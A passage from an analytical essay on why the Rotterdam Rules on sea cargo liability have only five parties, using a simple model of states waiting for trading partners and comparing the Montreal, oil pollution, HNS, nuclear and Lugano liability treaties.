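The European Shippers' Council campaigned against the treaty. The day after the ceremony, it called the modest turnout a sign of "growing concern among governments". Its secretary general, Nicolette van der Jagt, told FreightWaves that there were "still so many unanswered questions", and promised to help shippers "avoid the pitfalls" if the rules ever took effect. Among forwarders' associations, FIATA expressed serious concerns and CLECAT urged EU governments not to ratify. The European Commission had reservations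 about the rules for inland transport and proposed a regional regime instead.

Shippers were therefore divided, probably in part because the American league's members could expect to negotiate volume contracts, though big European shippers could do the same. European shippers also had more to lose from the inland rules, because they already had road and rail treaties with higher liability limits.

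Critics also complained that the text was too long and technical, and that it would make a century of case law useless. Eight maritime lawyers, including Sturley, published a joint reply to the shippers and forwarders in August 2009. The CMI argues that the treaty keeps much of the Hague wording, so the old decisions remain relevant. Decisions on what counts as a peril of the sea should carry over easily, but no court has yet interpreted the order of proof in article 17 or the new categories of parties.

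Lee also reports the criticism that article 17 unfairly makes the claimant prove that the ship was unseaworthy, when only the carrier knows its condition. The treaty softens this burden considerably, because the claimant only has to show that unseaworthiness probably caused the loss, and only after the carrier has proved a listed event. Article 23 also requires each side to give the other access to relevant records. But a buyer who suspects a rusted hatch cover would still have to find and pay an expert.

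The Montevideo Declaration, a text by a group of South American maritime lawyers, attacked the treaty. The CMI replied that their complaints had "little substance", overlooked the need for compromise and offered no other way to restore uniformity. The last point matters little to a government that finds the Hague-Visby Rules tolerable, since it can keep them.

### Twenty-five signatures and five members

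Sixteen states signed on the opening day, 23 September 2009, and four more within a month. Those twenty accounted for over 25% of world trade, according to Maritime Professional's *20th Signature on Rotterdam Rules*. They included the United States, France, the Netherlands, Norway and Greece. Five more states had signed by September 2013, and no state has signed since. Shortly after the ceremony, Lee listed Canada, Germany, Italy, Australia, Japan, South Korea and China as missing, and none of them has signed yet.

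Ratifications came slowly and then stopped. The dates below are from UNCITRAL's status list. The Dutch government's record of the treaty, Overheid.nl's *United Nations Convention on Contracts for the International Carriage of Goods*, lists the same five members.

| State | Became a party |
|---|---|
| Spain | 19 January 2011 |
| Togo | 17 July 2012 |
| Congo | 28 January 2014 |
| Cameroon | 11 October 2017 |
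| Benin (acceded without signing) | 7 November 2019 |

Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden have passed laws that would allow them to ratify, but are waiting for their larger trading partners. As of late 2026, the Rotterdam Rules had five of the twenty members they need to enter into force. Article 94 adds a waiting period of at least a year, so they could not enter into force before January 2028 even if fifteen more members joined in December 2026.

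## Why states waited for one another

The Hamburg Rules and the Rotterdam Rules both stalled, although almost opposite groups supported them. Carriers and their insurers opposed the Hamburg Rules and campaigned for the Rotterdam Rules, but the largest trading states have joined neither.

The explanation that best fits the Rotterdam Rules is that governments waited for their trading partners to ratify first. Many were watching the United States, where ratification stalled over an objection from the country's own ports. People in the trade have blamed carriers, the content of the texts, busy legislatures and the small sums at stake once insurance has paid. A state can also copy the provisions it likes without joining either convention. Each of these factors explains part of the record.

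### Carriers and the content of the texts

Opposition from carriers largely explains why the Hamburg Rules failed in rich countries. Such opposition had not stopped Australia's 1904 Act, but cargo insurers also opposed the Hamburg Rules, and in the United States the two groups effectively had a veto.

This explanation fails for the Rotterdam Rules. In 2008 Knud Pontoppidan, an executive at the shipping line Maersk, told a CMI conference that he thought he spoke for all shipowners in wanting governments to ratify quickly and in large numbers. Four years later Andrew Bardot of the International Group, which represents the protection and indemnity clubs, conceded that the new rules would raise the cost of claims, but called this "a price worth paying if widespread ratification promotes the cause of uniformity". Carriers were willing to pay more to get common rules, but they would get them only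 if many states joined.

The content of the Hamburg Rules clearly put off some governments, such as those that wanted to keep the nautical fault defence. In 2009, Schelin thought the Rotterdam Rules, judging by their content alone, were also unlikely to become the world standard, because important trading states objected to the coverage of inland transport, the liability limits or the provisions on volume contracts. He added that governments sometimes leave a negotiation unhappy but ratify a few years later.

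Objections like these may be why Germany, Japan and China never signed. But twenty-five governments found the text acceptable enough to sign, and the objections are a poor explanation for why twenty-one of them have not ratified it.

Norway is the clearest case. Erik Røsæg, a law professor at the University of Oslo, explained the reasoning of the country's maritime law commission in a 2024 paper for the CMI. He considers the treaty imperfect but better than any alternative, and sees nothing in its substance that justifies rejecting it. The commission nevertheless advised Norway to wait, because it cared more about having the same rules as other countries than about how good the rules were.

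### Crowded legislatures, small stakes and borrowed rules

Congress was too busy for the Hague Rules in the early 1930s, but lack of time explains much less about the later treaties, because legislatures kept finding time for cargo law. Australia's Parliament scheduled the Hamburg Rules and then put them off, and Canada's received regular reports on them for years. Denmark passed a law to implement the Rotterdam Rules in 2013, and India and China both adopted new carriage statutes in 2025. In the United States, there is no sign that any president has sent the Rotterdam Rules to the Senate, so a lack of Senate time does not appear to be the obstacle.

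The small stakes are a better explanation, and they apply to both treaties. A new liability rule mainly moves money between insurers, so a minister gains little by working on it. Røsæg argues in the same CMI paper that inflation has removed most of the value of the liability limits, even those in the Rotterdam Rules. He also doubts that countries like Norway need mandatory rules as much as they once did, because carriers regularly include the standard rules in their contracts voluntarily.

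Low stakes can explain why neither treaty had many determined champions in government, but they explain the determined opponents less well. Probably the average stake was small, but a few groups, such as American ports and European shippers, expected to lose something definite. These groups had more reason to fight than the many traders who might each have gained a little.

The history of the Hamburg Rules fits well with the explanation that states borrowed provisions instead of joining. The Nordic countries, Australia and China each adopted some of the provisions but kept a law based mainly on Hague-Visby. They then had less reason to join, since they already had the parts they wanted.

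States have a mixed record of copying the Rotterdam Rules into their own law before ratifying them. Six Central African states had put the Rules into a shared code by 2012, according to a conference report that the CMI summarises. Two of them, Cameroon and Congo, later ratified the Rules, so copying did not replace ratification there. Norway's commission advised against copying from the Rules before ratification. The Norwegian code already combined Hague-Visby with parts of Hamburg, and the commission thought a third source would make it too complex.

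### A simple model of joining

A simple model shows how a treaty can stall even if every state would gain from it. Suppose a state joins if V × s > c, where V is the value of having the same rules as everyone else, s is the other members' share of world trade, and c is what the state loses by switching to the new rules.

Suppose V is 100 and five states hold 30, 25, 20, 15 and 10 per cent of trade. The two smallest have a switching cost of 5, perhaps because they never joined the older treaty. The other three have a switching cost of 25 because their courts, insurers and standard contracts rely on the old rules.

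The two smallest states gain if they join together. The state with 15 per cent of trade gets a benefit of 10 from its partner's membership, and the state with 10 per cent gets 15, while each has a switching cost of 5. But no larger state follows them, because they hold 25 per cent of trade between them, and the benefit of 25 from joining them only equals a larger state's switching cost.

| Share of trade | Switching cost | Net gain if the only other members come from the smallest pair | Net gain if all five join |
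|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 25 | 0 | 45 |
| 25% | 25 | 0 | 50 |
| 20% | 25 | 0 | 55 |
| 15% | 5 | 5 | 80 |
| 10% | 5 | 10 | 85 |

The treaty can therefore stay at two members for ever, although all five states would be better off inside it. The largest state could break the deadlock. If it joined first, even without the small pair, its 30 per cent would be worth 30 to each of the others, which is more than any of them would lose by switching. They would all join, and the largest state would gain a net 45. But if nobody followed, it would lose 25, so it has to expect the others to follow before it joins.

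Small members help in this example. Once the pair has joined, the first large state to follow will at worst break even. The pair can offer this protection only because it holds a quarter of all trade. Togo, Congo, Cameroon, Benin and even Spain together hold far too little to protect a large state in this way.

The value of uniformity matters as much as expectations do. If V is 30 instead of 100, full membership is worth only 21 to the largest state, 22.5 to the second and 24 to the third. None of them would give up 25 for that, even with a guarantee that everyone else would join. The large states stay out whether they are waiting or indifferent. An observer could tell which only if a major state ratified, because only states that had been waiting would follow.

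There is some evidence that uniformity is worth less to the industry than its associations suggest. Carriers and shippers could adopt the Rotterdam Rules by contract, as they already do with the York-Antwerp Rules on sharing the cost of a rescue. The CMI treats this as a last resort, and apart from some African trades there is little sign that anyone does it. However, there are legal obstacles to doing so. The law firm Norton Rose Fulbright (2016) found no reported American case on whether such a clause would displace the 1936 Act, which lets a carrier accept more liability than the Act imposes but not less. A single carrier, like a single state, also gains little uniformity by acting alone.

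The Hamburg Rules resemble the example after the two small states have joined. In 1999 a CMI report counted twenty-five members, of which thirteen had never belonged to the 1924 treaty. Of the other twelve, only one appeared to have left it, although the Hamburg Rules required them all to do so. Joining therefore meant giving up very little for nearly all of these states. When the Hamburg Rules had thirty-four members, a paper published by the OSCE, a regional security organisation, put their share of global trade at about 5 per cent. In the model, joining a group that size is worth 5, well below the 25 that a large state would have to give up.

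### What the model leaves out

Governments care about their own trading partners more than about shares of world trade. Canada's transport department used roughly the right measure when it calculated how much of the country's seaborne trade was with members of each treaty. By that measure, Denmark might reasonably follow Germany and Sweden whatever the United States did.

How much a state loses by switching also depends on what other states do. A state that leaves the Hague-Visby Rules loses uniformity with every state that stays, so the first to leave loses the most and the last loses almost nothing. This makes going first even less attractive than in the example and helps the older rules survive.

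Some states have reasons to join other than uniformity. A country that owns few ships and imports a lot of cargo might benefit from switching to the Hamburg Rules even if none of its trading partners did. This is probably a better explanation of why Zambia or Kenya joined than any calculation about shares of trade.

A more serious problem for the waiting explanation is that a state gives up very little by ratifying the Rotterdam Rules early, because it keeps its old law until the treaty enters into force. If the United States ratified tomorrow, nothing would change for its traders until at least fourteen more states had joined.

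States waited partly because the Rotterdam Rules' entry into force depends on how many states ratify, not on how much they trade. Twenty small states could bring the treaty into force, leaving a large state that joined early sharing rules with hardly any of its trading partners. In the five-state example, negotiators could remove this risk by having the treaty take effect only once its members hold more than 55 per cent of trade. Even the largest state would then know that the other members held more than 25 per cent, enough to make joining worthwhile. Ratifying also takes up officials' and legislators' time, even if the treaty never takes effect.

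The model's largest omission is that it treats a state as a single decision-maker. In the United States, the executive branch and most of the affected trades favoured the treaty, but a small domestic group was able to delay it.

### The American signature

By early October 2009, soon after the United States signed the Rotterdam Rules, State Department officials had indicated that the treaty would go to the Senate in early 2010, according to *New Rotterdam Rules For Maritime Shipping* (2009), a client note from the law firm Crowell & Moring. The department did not finish its "ratification package" until June 2013. It then sent the package to the Justice Department and two maritime agencies for review. Standard Club, a protection and indemnity club, expected them to finish by the end of July, after which the president would send the treaty to the Senate, according to its notice *Rotterdam Rules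 Clear Significant Hurdle on Way to Ratification* (2013).

Three years later this had still not happened. Norton Rose Fulbright reported in July 2016 that the main reason was opposition from some port authorities and terminal operators. A State Department official had said in May that the executive branch favoured ratification and was looking for a way forward.

The ports object to article 19, which makes businesses that handle cargo in port directly liable to the cargo's owner in some circumstances. The 1936 Act has no such provision. Some American ports also belong to state governments, which may be immune from lawsuits, and how that immunity would fit with article 19 is unclear. The United States cannot opt out of the article, because the treaty forbids reservations.

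Some lawyers have proposed reading the treaty narrowly to avoid the conflict. Røsæg points out in a paper for the CMI that other countries might not accept that reading. Even if they accepted it, courts might also read other articles narrowly, which would make the treaty less useful for harmonising the law.

The Maritime Law Association of the United States believes the ports have misjudged their interests. Under the treaty, a terminal that a cargo owner sues automatically gets the carrier's defences and liability limits. Today it relies on a "Himalaya clause", a term in the carrier's contract that extends those protections to businesses working for the carrier. The association adds that ports can negotiate reimbursement from carriers and buy insurance. This is a good answer for a private terminal that cargo owners can already sue for negligence, but a weaker one for a state-owned port that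 may now be immune.

The president needs a two-thirds vote in the Senate to ratify a treaty. Few voters have heard of this one, so politicians gain little by overriding even a small group of objectors. The objectors oppose a single article, but their objection has effects far beyond the United States because other governments were waiting for the Americans to ratify first.

The treaty's supporters have been unable to settle who should go first. Farrell (2022), the association's president, argued in *To Support U.S. Interests, Ratify UNCLOS and Rotterdam Rules* that "The U.S. has to make the first move" and that other maritime countries would then join. According to the CMI, by May 2024 he was urging other countries to take the lead and hoping the United States would follow.

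Other countries followed the United States in the 1930s, and both Standard Club and Norton Rose Fulbright reported a general expectation that they would do so again. But most of the people who repeat this prediction want the treaty to succeed. A government with no interest in the treaty also loses nothing by saying it is waiting for the United States.

Other states do not always wait for the United States. Farrell's article also urged the United States to ratify the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, which 161 other countries and the European Union had already joined. Members get benefits that outsiders do not, such as the right to a seat on the commission that deals with claims to the continental shelf.

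A treaty on private claims between businesses offers much less of this. Norway's commission concluded that Norwegian carriers would rarely or never lose out if the country delayed. Most countries apply such rules equally to everyone, so a Norwegian shipowner in a Spanish court would have the same defences and liability limits as a Spanish one. A state therefore loses almost nothing by staying outside and can easily wait.

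### European laws that wait for partners

The best evidence that governments were waiting comes from northern Europe, where several did substantial work to prepare for ratifying the Rotterdam Rules. Pontoppidan reported in 2008 that Nordic shipowners had promised to help Denmark, Norway and Sweden get ready to ratify in 2010 or 2011. According to a CMI summary of its 2012 conference, Denmark, the Netherlands and Norway had made the political decision to ratify. Denmark's implementing law followed in June 2013, but none of these countries has ratified.

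The CMI lists Denmark, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden among the countries that have already passed laws for the purpose, but it may be wrong about Norway and Sweden. Røsæg cites the Danish law, but only official reports for Norway (2012) and Sweden (2018). Norway's commission also recommended that its draft legislation take effect only after ratification.

The commission thought Norway should ratify only if the treaty was fairly clearly on its way to becoming the new standard. It thought this unlikely until either the United States or the largest EU countries had ratified. It considered whether Norway should go first to encourage the others, but decided that the influence of even a relatively large shipping nation was easy to exaggerate, and that Norway could express political support just as clearly without ratifying. If Norway ratified and few others did, its rules would differ from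 those of most of its partners. In the model's terms, the commission saw Norway as a small state whose membership would not lead others to join, but with a large state's switching cost.

By 2024 Røsæg doubted that the condition would ever be met. He saw little movement in the United States or among the major maritime nations of Europe.

EU member states have given the EU their powers over which courts can hear a case and over the recognition of foreign judgments, which the treaty's optional chapters cover. A member state that wants the benefit of those chapters therefore has to coordinate with the EU, and Røsæg saw no sign that the treaty was on the EU's agenda. Norway is outside the EU and could accept the chapters alone, but the commission advised against it to keep Norway in line with its Nordic neighbours in the EU.

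Schelin had warned that once the European Commission formally proposed the regional regime it preferred, the subject would become a matter for the EU as a whole. A minority of member states that disliked the Rotterdam Rules could then try to stop the others from ratifying, because EU transport laws need more than a simple majority.

Spain ratified in 2011 despite these shared powers. The only declarations that Overheid.nl lists for Spain concern Gibraltar, so Spain joined without the optional chapters on courts and arbitration. France and Greece, which signed on the same day as Spain, could presumably have joined the same way. The EU's powers may make ratification slower and less attractive, but they do not explain why so few members have tried.

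### China and India stay with the older rules

Schelin suggested in 2009 that if the United States ratified the treaty, China, South Korea and Japan might follow, and then other countries around the Pacific and in Europe. He expected a "huge success" if the United States, China and a few other important trading nations ratified within a few years. Otherwise, he expected the treaty to end up in the "UN cemetery for dead conventions". Neither the United States nor China has ratified it, and China has since rewritten its own law on a different model.

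China's revised Maritime Code took effect on 1 May 2026, replacing one that had hardly changed in more than thirty years. Its cargo chapter still largely follows the Hague-Visby Rules. According to Gard's *The New China Maritime Code* (2026), proposals for a full Rotterdam-style regime failed after the shipping industry resisted them. Carriers keep the nautical fault defence on international voyages. On voyages between Chinese ports, they lose both that defence and the fire defence, and must keep the ship seaworthy throughout.

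This resistance may be compatible with the support that shipowners' associations gave the treaty. Bardot had said that higher claims were worth paying for if many states ratified, but a Chinese statute with the same content would have brought the higher claims without common rules elsewhere. This is only a plausible reading, because Gard does not report the industry's arguments.

China's different rules for domestic and international voyages fit the idea that states waited for one another fairly well. Chinese legislators evidently did not regard the nautical fault defence as indispensable to shipping, since they abolished it on domestic voyages, where only Chinese law was involved. They kept it on routes where most other countries' carriers still have it. But the maritime code's cargo chapter had not previously covered domestic carriage, so the stricter domestic rules may simply continue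 a separate tradition.

*Key Amendments to China's New Maritime Code*, a guide from Skuld, another marine insurer, lists the provisions that China also borrowed from the treaty. A carrier's duty of care now covers receiving and delivering the goods as well as carrying them. If the carrier's document states that the freight has been paid, the carrier can no longer hold the cargo for unpaid freight, unless the receiver is also the shipper. A new section on electronic records draws on both the Rotterdam Rules and UNCITRAL's model law.

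The code also redefines the "actual carrier" to include terminal operators. They can now be liable for damage that occurs while they handle cargo, but they can limit what they pay. American ports have opposed a similar rule for years. China adopted its rule without joining the treaty, and Gard presents it mainly as a protection for terminals.

Under article 295 of the code, the cargo chapter applies to every international contract of carriage by sea with a Chinese port of loading or discharge, whatever law the bill of lading names. If the United States and the EU both joined the Rotterdam Rules, a Chinese court would still apply Chinese rules to a crate shipped from Shanghai to Rotterdam. China's absence reduces other states' gain from the treaty but does not necessarily eliminate it. In the five-state example, if the state with 20 per cent of trade refuses to join but the other three follow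 the largest state, the largest state's net gain falls from 45 to 25.

India made a more conservative choice than China. Its Carriage of Goods by Sea Act of 2025 replaced a statute from 1925 and adopted the Hague Rules as amended by the protocols. The Rotterdam text had been available for almost seventeen years by then, and India could have copied it just as easily. India may have wanted to match the rules that most of its trading partners use, but familiarity and a century of case law would be enough to explain the choice.

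Both statutes make it less likely that American ratification would start the chain of events Schelin described. Two of Asia's largest economies have recently updated their law, and the courts, insurers and carriers who use it are still adjusting. Persuading either government to replace its law again will be harder than it would have been in 2009, when both still had old statutes.

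## Which other liability treaties gained members, and by what clauses

The Hamburg and Rotterdam Rules both cover sea cargo, so they cannot show whether states avoid liability treaties in general or only new ones in that trade. Governments have also written liability treaties for aircraft, oil tankers, chemicals, nuclear reactors, factories and waste, with very different results. The table also includes one recent shipping treaty that is not about liability but had the same sponsors as the Rotterdam Rules.

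| Treaty | Adopted | Entry into force | Parties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Convention (air carriage) | 28 May 1999 | 4 November 2003 | 144 states and the EU |
| Oil pollution conventions, 1992 versions | 27 November 1992 | 30 May 1996 | At least 122 in each |
| Vienna Convention (nuclear) | 21 May 1963 | 12 November 1977 | 48 |
| Paris Convention (nuclear) | 29 July 1960 | 1 April 1968 | 16 |
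| HNS Convention (hazardous cargo) | 3 May 1996, rewritten 30 April 2010 | Due 29 November 2027 | 13 |
| Supplementary nuclear convention | 12 September 1997 | 15 April 2015 | 12 |
| Basel Protocol (waste) | 10 December 1999 | Not in force | 12 |
| Beijing Convention (court sales of ships) | 7 December 2022 | 17 February 2026 | 4 states and the EU |
| Lugano Convention (environmental damage) | 21 June 1993 | Not in force | None |

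Most of these counts date from 2026. The number of ratifications each treaty needed to enter into force explains little of the ranking. Montreal has the most members even though it needed thirty ratifications, more than any other treaty in the table, while Lugano needed three and has no members.

### How Montreal replaced a patched treaty

The Montreal Convention shows that a new treaty can replace an old liability treaty. Its predecessor, the Warsaw Convention of 1929, set airlines' liability for passengers, baggage and cargo. Governments amended it by protocol in 1955 and wrote further texts in 1961, 1971 and 1975, each binding only the states that joined it. The Polish government, which keeps the treaty's records, counts 152 parties to the original and 137 to the 1955 protocol in *Contracting Parties to the Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules*. The law for a flight therefore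 depended on which texts the countries at both ends had accepted. UNCITRAL's delegates had decided against writing another protocol to the Hague Rules because of this kind of problem.

The Montreal Convention took a little over four years to enter into force. The United States and Cameroon ratified it on 5 September 2003, which took the total past thirty. The EU and thirteen of its fifteen members joined on 29 April 2004 (Greece and Portugal had already joined). By the end of 2004 the treaty had 61 member states, almost twice as many as when the United States ratified, going by the dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules for International Carriage by Air*. China joined in 2005, India in 2009 and Russia in 2017.

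This resembles the chain reaction that supporters of the Rotterdam Rules hope the United States will start, although at least twenty-eight states, including Japan, Mexico and Canada, had joined before the United States did. The EU's timing also had a separate cause, since its members had transferred their powers over passenger liability to the EU and so had a reason to act together.

I think a better explanation lies in how the new treaty treated the old one.

 

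A state can join the Montreal Convention without leaving the Warsaw Convention. Montreal prevails between states that belong to both, according to the entry *Convention for the Unification of Certain Rules relating to International Carriage* in LegaCarta, a database of trade treaties. Montreal covers a one-way flight only if it begins and ends in member states. Australia joined in 2008 and Indonesia in 2017, so between those dates a one-way ticket from Sydney to Jakarta stayed under Warsaw, and Australia lost nothing by joining first.

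The Hamburg and Rotterdam Rules take the opposite approach and require members to denounce the earlier conventions. Under Montreal's rule, a state in the five-state example loses almost nothing by switching, and each new partner adds a benefit. The drawback was that the old and new treaties overlapped in air law for years, though the overlap shrank as more states joined.

Other factors besides the clause helped the 1999 treaty gain members. The United States announced in 1965 that it would leave the Warsaw Convention over its low limits, and withdrew the notice only when airlines agreed to pay more on routes serving the country. In 1995 airlines began to waive the limit for passengers. By 1999 they had already agreed to pay most of the higher compensation, so the treaty had no organised opponent comparable to the carriers who fought the Hamburg Rules. The treaty also covered dead and injured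 passengers, whom voters care about far more than damaged cargo. Cargo owners got their new rules in the same text.

An existing institution, the UN's aviation agency ICAO, also helped recruit members. Its assembly has a resolution urging every state to join, and its *Chronological List of Ratifications and Other Depositary Activities* (2026) records Turkmenistan and Grenada joining this year. UNCITRAL also promotes its treaties, but it does not regulate shipping, and transport ministries deal with it much less often than with ICAO.

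The Montreal Convention makes a small concession to governments by letting them exclude military charters and their own non-commercial flights. Canada, Germany and many others have done so. If other states had accepted a similar exception for publicly owned ports in the Rotterdam Rules, it might have met part of the American objection to article 19.

The treaty also keeps its limits from becoming outdated through a form of tacit amendment. Every five years ICAO checks the limits against inflation. If prices have risen by more than 10%, it announces new limits, which take effect six months later unless a majority of members object. The cargo limit began at 17 SDR per kilogram and reached 26 SDR in the revision ICAO published in 2024. An airline would now owe up to 10,400 SDR for the 400-kilogram crate with a machine worth 20,000 SDR. A sea carrier under the Hague-Visby Rules would owe up to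 800 SDR, the same as in 1979.

### Oil spills: insurance checked in port and a fund behind it

The tanker *Torrey Canyon* ran aground off Cornwall in 1967. The Danish Maritime Authority traces the international oil compensation funds to that wreck, according to MarineLink's *Wakashio Spill Highlights Importance of Adopting Latest International Legal Instruments*. Governments adopted a convention on shipowners' liability in 1969 and another on a compensation fund in 1971, then rewrote both in 1992.

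Under these conventions a tanker's owner is strictly liable (liable without proof of fault), with a few exceptions such as war. In return, the owner's liability has a limit based on the ship's size. According to IOPC Funds (2025), which runs the compensation funds, the limit is 4.51 million SDR for ships of up to 5,000 gross tons, plus 631 SDR for each additional ton, up to a maximum of 89.77 million SDR. For a 50,000-ton tanker that comes to about 32.9 million SDR. The 1992 Fund, financed by companies that receive oil by sea, pays compensation above the owner's limit until the total reaches 203 million SDR.

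If the tanker causes 300 million SDR of damage, the owner's insurer and the Fund together cover about two-thirds of it. A 2003 protocol created a Supplementary Fund that raises the ceiling to 750 million SDR, so claimants whose country also belongs to it recover everything. In January 2026 the 1992 Fund had 122 member states and the Supplementary Fund 33, according to IOPC Funds' *Status of the 1992 Fund Convention and the Supplementary Fund Protocol* (2026). The Solomon Islands were due to join both on 27 November. States that disagree about how much compensation is enough can therefore share one basic system, whereas the Rotterdam Rules have only a single pair of limits.

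Tankers carrying more than 2,000 tons of oil must have a certificate showing that they are insured up to the liability limit. Protection and indemnity clubs usually provide the cover. Member states must check that any such tanker using their ports is insured, whatever its flag. An owner whose ship is registered in a non-member state must therefore buy the insurance or stop trading with members. This gives the treaty reach that no cargo convention has, but it works only because a ship has to enter a port to do business.

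A certificate is also of little use if the insurer does not pay. CMI's *International Maritime Organization. The IOPC Funds*, an account of meetings in November 2025, describes worries about the "dark fleet", tankers that carry Russian oil and hide their positions. If such a ship caused a spill and its insurer did not pay, the 1992 Fund might have to cover the shortfall. The Funds' director urged governments to verify insurers as well as certificates.

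The fund compensates only damage suffered in member states, which gives states a direct reason to join. A country whose companies import little oil contributes little or nothing. Nauru, Niue and Tuvalu are members. In IOPC Funds' *Annual Report 2025* (2026), one of the organisation's chairs calls it "reassuring" that the Solomon Islands, with their vulnerable coast, will have the extra protection. The Rotterdam Rules offer no comparable reward.

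The United States is not on the Fund's list of members, and China's membership covers only Hong Kong. The oil regime therefore spread without the United States, which other countries say they are waiting for in cargo law.

It also shows that a treaty can require its members to denounce older treaties and still succeed. The 1992 texts required members to leave the older versions, but only once companies in the new Fund's member states were receiving at least 750 million tons of oil a year. The members then left together in May 1998. Under the Rotterdam Rules, any twenty ratifications trigger the same duty.

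The 1992 conventions also have a tacit amendment procedure. The legal committee of the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency, can vote to raise the limits, and the increase takes effect unless a quarter of the members object. The committee used this power to raise the shipowner's limits by about 50% from November 2003, and they were still at that level in 2025. Somebody has to propose each increase because the limits aren't automatically linked to inflation, as Montreal's are.

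### The same design took thirty-one years for chemicals

The HNS Convention, on hazardous and noxious substances, comes close to testing whether these clauses are enough to attract members. The International Chamber of Shipping's 2013 brochure *Promoting maritime treaty ratification* describes it as modelled on the "highly successful" oil regime. Shipowners are strictly liable and must carry certified insurance, and a fund paid for by cargo receivers covers further losses. IMO puts the ceiling on compensation at 250 million SDR per incident and expects about 65,000 ships to need certificates.

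The HNS Convention will have taken thirty-one years to enter into force, while the oil liability convention took less than six. One likely reason is that no chemical spill had the political effect of the *Torrey Canyon*. Another is that the cargo is much harder to count. The treaty covers more than 2,000 substances, and its fund can't bill receivers without records of who received what. Governments that joined the 1996 version mostly failed to report those figures.

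The 2010 protocol removed packaged goods from the calculation of contributions and made a cargo report a condition of joining. Three years later, ICS wrote that governments "should no longer have any reason to delay", but the delay continued for another thirteen years.

The protocol set three conditions for entry into force, which IMO's *Fulfilment of requirements for the entry into force* (2026) sets out:

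- at least twelve states had to join;
- four of them had to have at least 2 million gross tons of shipping each;
- receivers in the member states had to have taken in at least 40 million tonnes of relevant cargo in the previous year, not counting oil and gas, which have separate accounts.

Eight states had joined the 2010 Protocol to the HNS Convention by early 2026. Belgium, Germany, the Netherlands and Sweden joined at the same IMO meeting in April. The twelve reported 49,484,117 tonnes of contributing cargo for 2025, and the treaty met its last condition for entry into force on 29 May. Finland became the thirteenth member a month later, according to the HNS Convention website's *Status of the HNS Convention and 2010 Protocol*.

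The cargo condition was harder to meet than the fleet condition. Nine of the twelve states had large enough fleets, and only four were needed. But the first eight members together had received only 21.6 million tonnes of cargo. The total would have been 38.0 million without the Netherlands and 39.8 million without Belgium, both too low, so either country could have kept the treaty out of force by not joining.

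A threshold by weight protects a state that goes first, as the 55 per cent condition would in the five-state example. But it cannot make governments want the treaty, and it lets large states that haven't joined stop the treaty from entering into force. The four joint deposits reduced the risk of going first better than the threshold did, because no state had to join before the others.

### Nuclear accidents: one party pays

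The nuclear conventions use a different device, called channelling, which places all liability for an accident on the reactor's operator. Some people now propose to copy this model for AI. If a supplier's defective valve causes a leak, the neighbours can sue the operator and have to prove only that the leak caused their losses. They cannot sue the supplier, even if its carelessness caused the accident.

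WNTI's *Fundamentals of Nuclear Liability and International Framework* (2026), a factsheet from an industry body for nuclear transport, describes the other terms of the nuclear liability treaties. The operator must hold insurance or other financial security, and most countries cap its liability, though Germany, Japan and Switzerland do not. The courts of the country where the accident happened normally hear every claim, and other member countries must enforce their judgments. Victims therefore know whom to sue and should be able to collect, while suppliers are immune from claims. The obvious objections are that immunity gives suppliers less reason to be careful and that the cap may leave victims of a large accident without full compensation.

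The minimum caps differ widely. The Paris Convention now requires at least €700 million, while the revised Vienna Convention and the supplementary convention require at least 300 million SDR. The original Vienna Convention still requires only $5 million, measured by the value of gold in April 1963, which allows the same kind of argument about gold that the Hague Rules produced.

These principles have spread further than any one treaty. China, South Korea and South Africa have similar national laws but belong to none of the conventions. A convention helps a victim in another country only if both countries belong to it. Otherwise the parties must first settle which court hears the case, which law applies and who can be sued.

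Chernobyl prompted governments to adopt a Joint Protocol in 1988, which linked the Paris and Vienna systems. In 1997 they added the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, which any state can join, though the Joint Protocol does not connect it to the other two systems. Even after a disaster of that size, ratification was slow, and the supplementary convention took almost eighteen years to enter into force.

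Article XX of the *Convention on Supplementary Compensation for Nuclear Damage* (republished by the UK's FCDO, 2025) required five states with a combined 400,000 units of reactor capacity before the treaty could enter into force. This partly explains the delay, because the threshold couldn't be met without several of the largest nuclear powers. In September 2023, the convention's eleven members had about 180 power reactors, which the IAEA, the UN's nuclear agency, called the most under any single nuclear liability convention. A count of parties would rank the convention level with the Basel Protocol, which understates its reach.

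Members of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation are now trying to attract countries without nuclear reactors. Some of these countries would have to contribute to the shared fund after an accident elsewhere. In January 2026 the members agreed by consensus to drop that duty. With the current membership, the change would cost the fund about £4,000, according to the Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Explanatory Memorandum on an Amendment to the Convention on Supplementary Compensation* (2026). All twelve members must ratify the amendment before it takes effect, so that only one version is ever in force. This avoids the Hague-Visby problem, but it lets any one member delay an amendment, even one that costs this little.

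The department expects the change to encourage countries that are planning their first reactors and to reassure the companies that would build them. Suppliers have wanted this protection from the start, and a country that hopes to buy a reactor has good reason to offer it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Burkina Faso steps into nuclear era* reports that the country's legislature approved joining the Vienna Convention in January 2026, after the country had launched a nuclear programme with Russia. Sea cargo has no real equivalent to this commercial incentive, because ships call at Brazilian ports whether or not Brazil has joined a treaty.

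Updating the older Paris Convention was no quicker. A 2004 protocol raising its liability limits took effect only on 1 January 2022. The Nuclear Energy Agency records that thirteen states, all but one of them EU members, deposited their ratifications on the same day in December 2021.

### Lugano and Basel: no takers, or the wrong ones

In 1993 the Council of Europe, an organisation of European states separate from the EU, adopted the Lugano Convention, which would have made businesses strictly liable for damage from activities dangerous to the environment. The treaty's text, *Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (1993), required only three ratifications for it to take effect, two of them from Council of Europe members. Nine states signed it, but according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Convention on Civil Liability for damage*, none has ratified it.

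Unusually, governments gave their reasons in writing when a UN commission asked them in 2001 why they had not joined. Eleven replied in UNECE's *Responses to the Questionnaire on the Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (2001). Austria had drafted a law but stopped to wait for the EU, and Greece and Spain were waiting for the EU too. Norway gave the same reason, and added that it did not know what Denmark and Sweden would do and that its insurers said the compulsory cover would be difficult to provide. These replies are direct evidence that states wait for one another, and one of these states later held back from the Rotterdam Rules.

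Governments also raised many objections to the text in their replies. Britain called the definition of environmental damage vague and potentially very wide, since it included landscape and heritage and did not exclude trivial harm. Sweden disliked the thirty-year limit for bringing claims. Switzerland would have had to amend several domestic laws. Croatia thought that hardly anyone had heard of the convention. These complaints are specific enough to take seriously, though governments answering a questionnaire may prefer to give a respectable legal reason rather than a political one. The EU then adopted its own directive on environmental liability in 2004, after which its members had little reason to reconsider the Lugano Convention.

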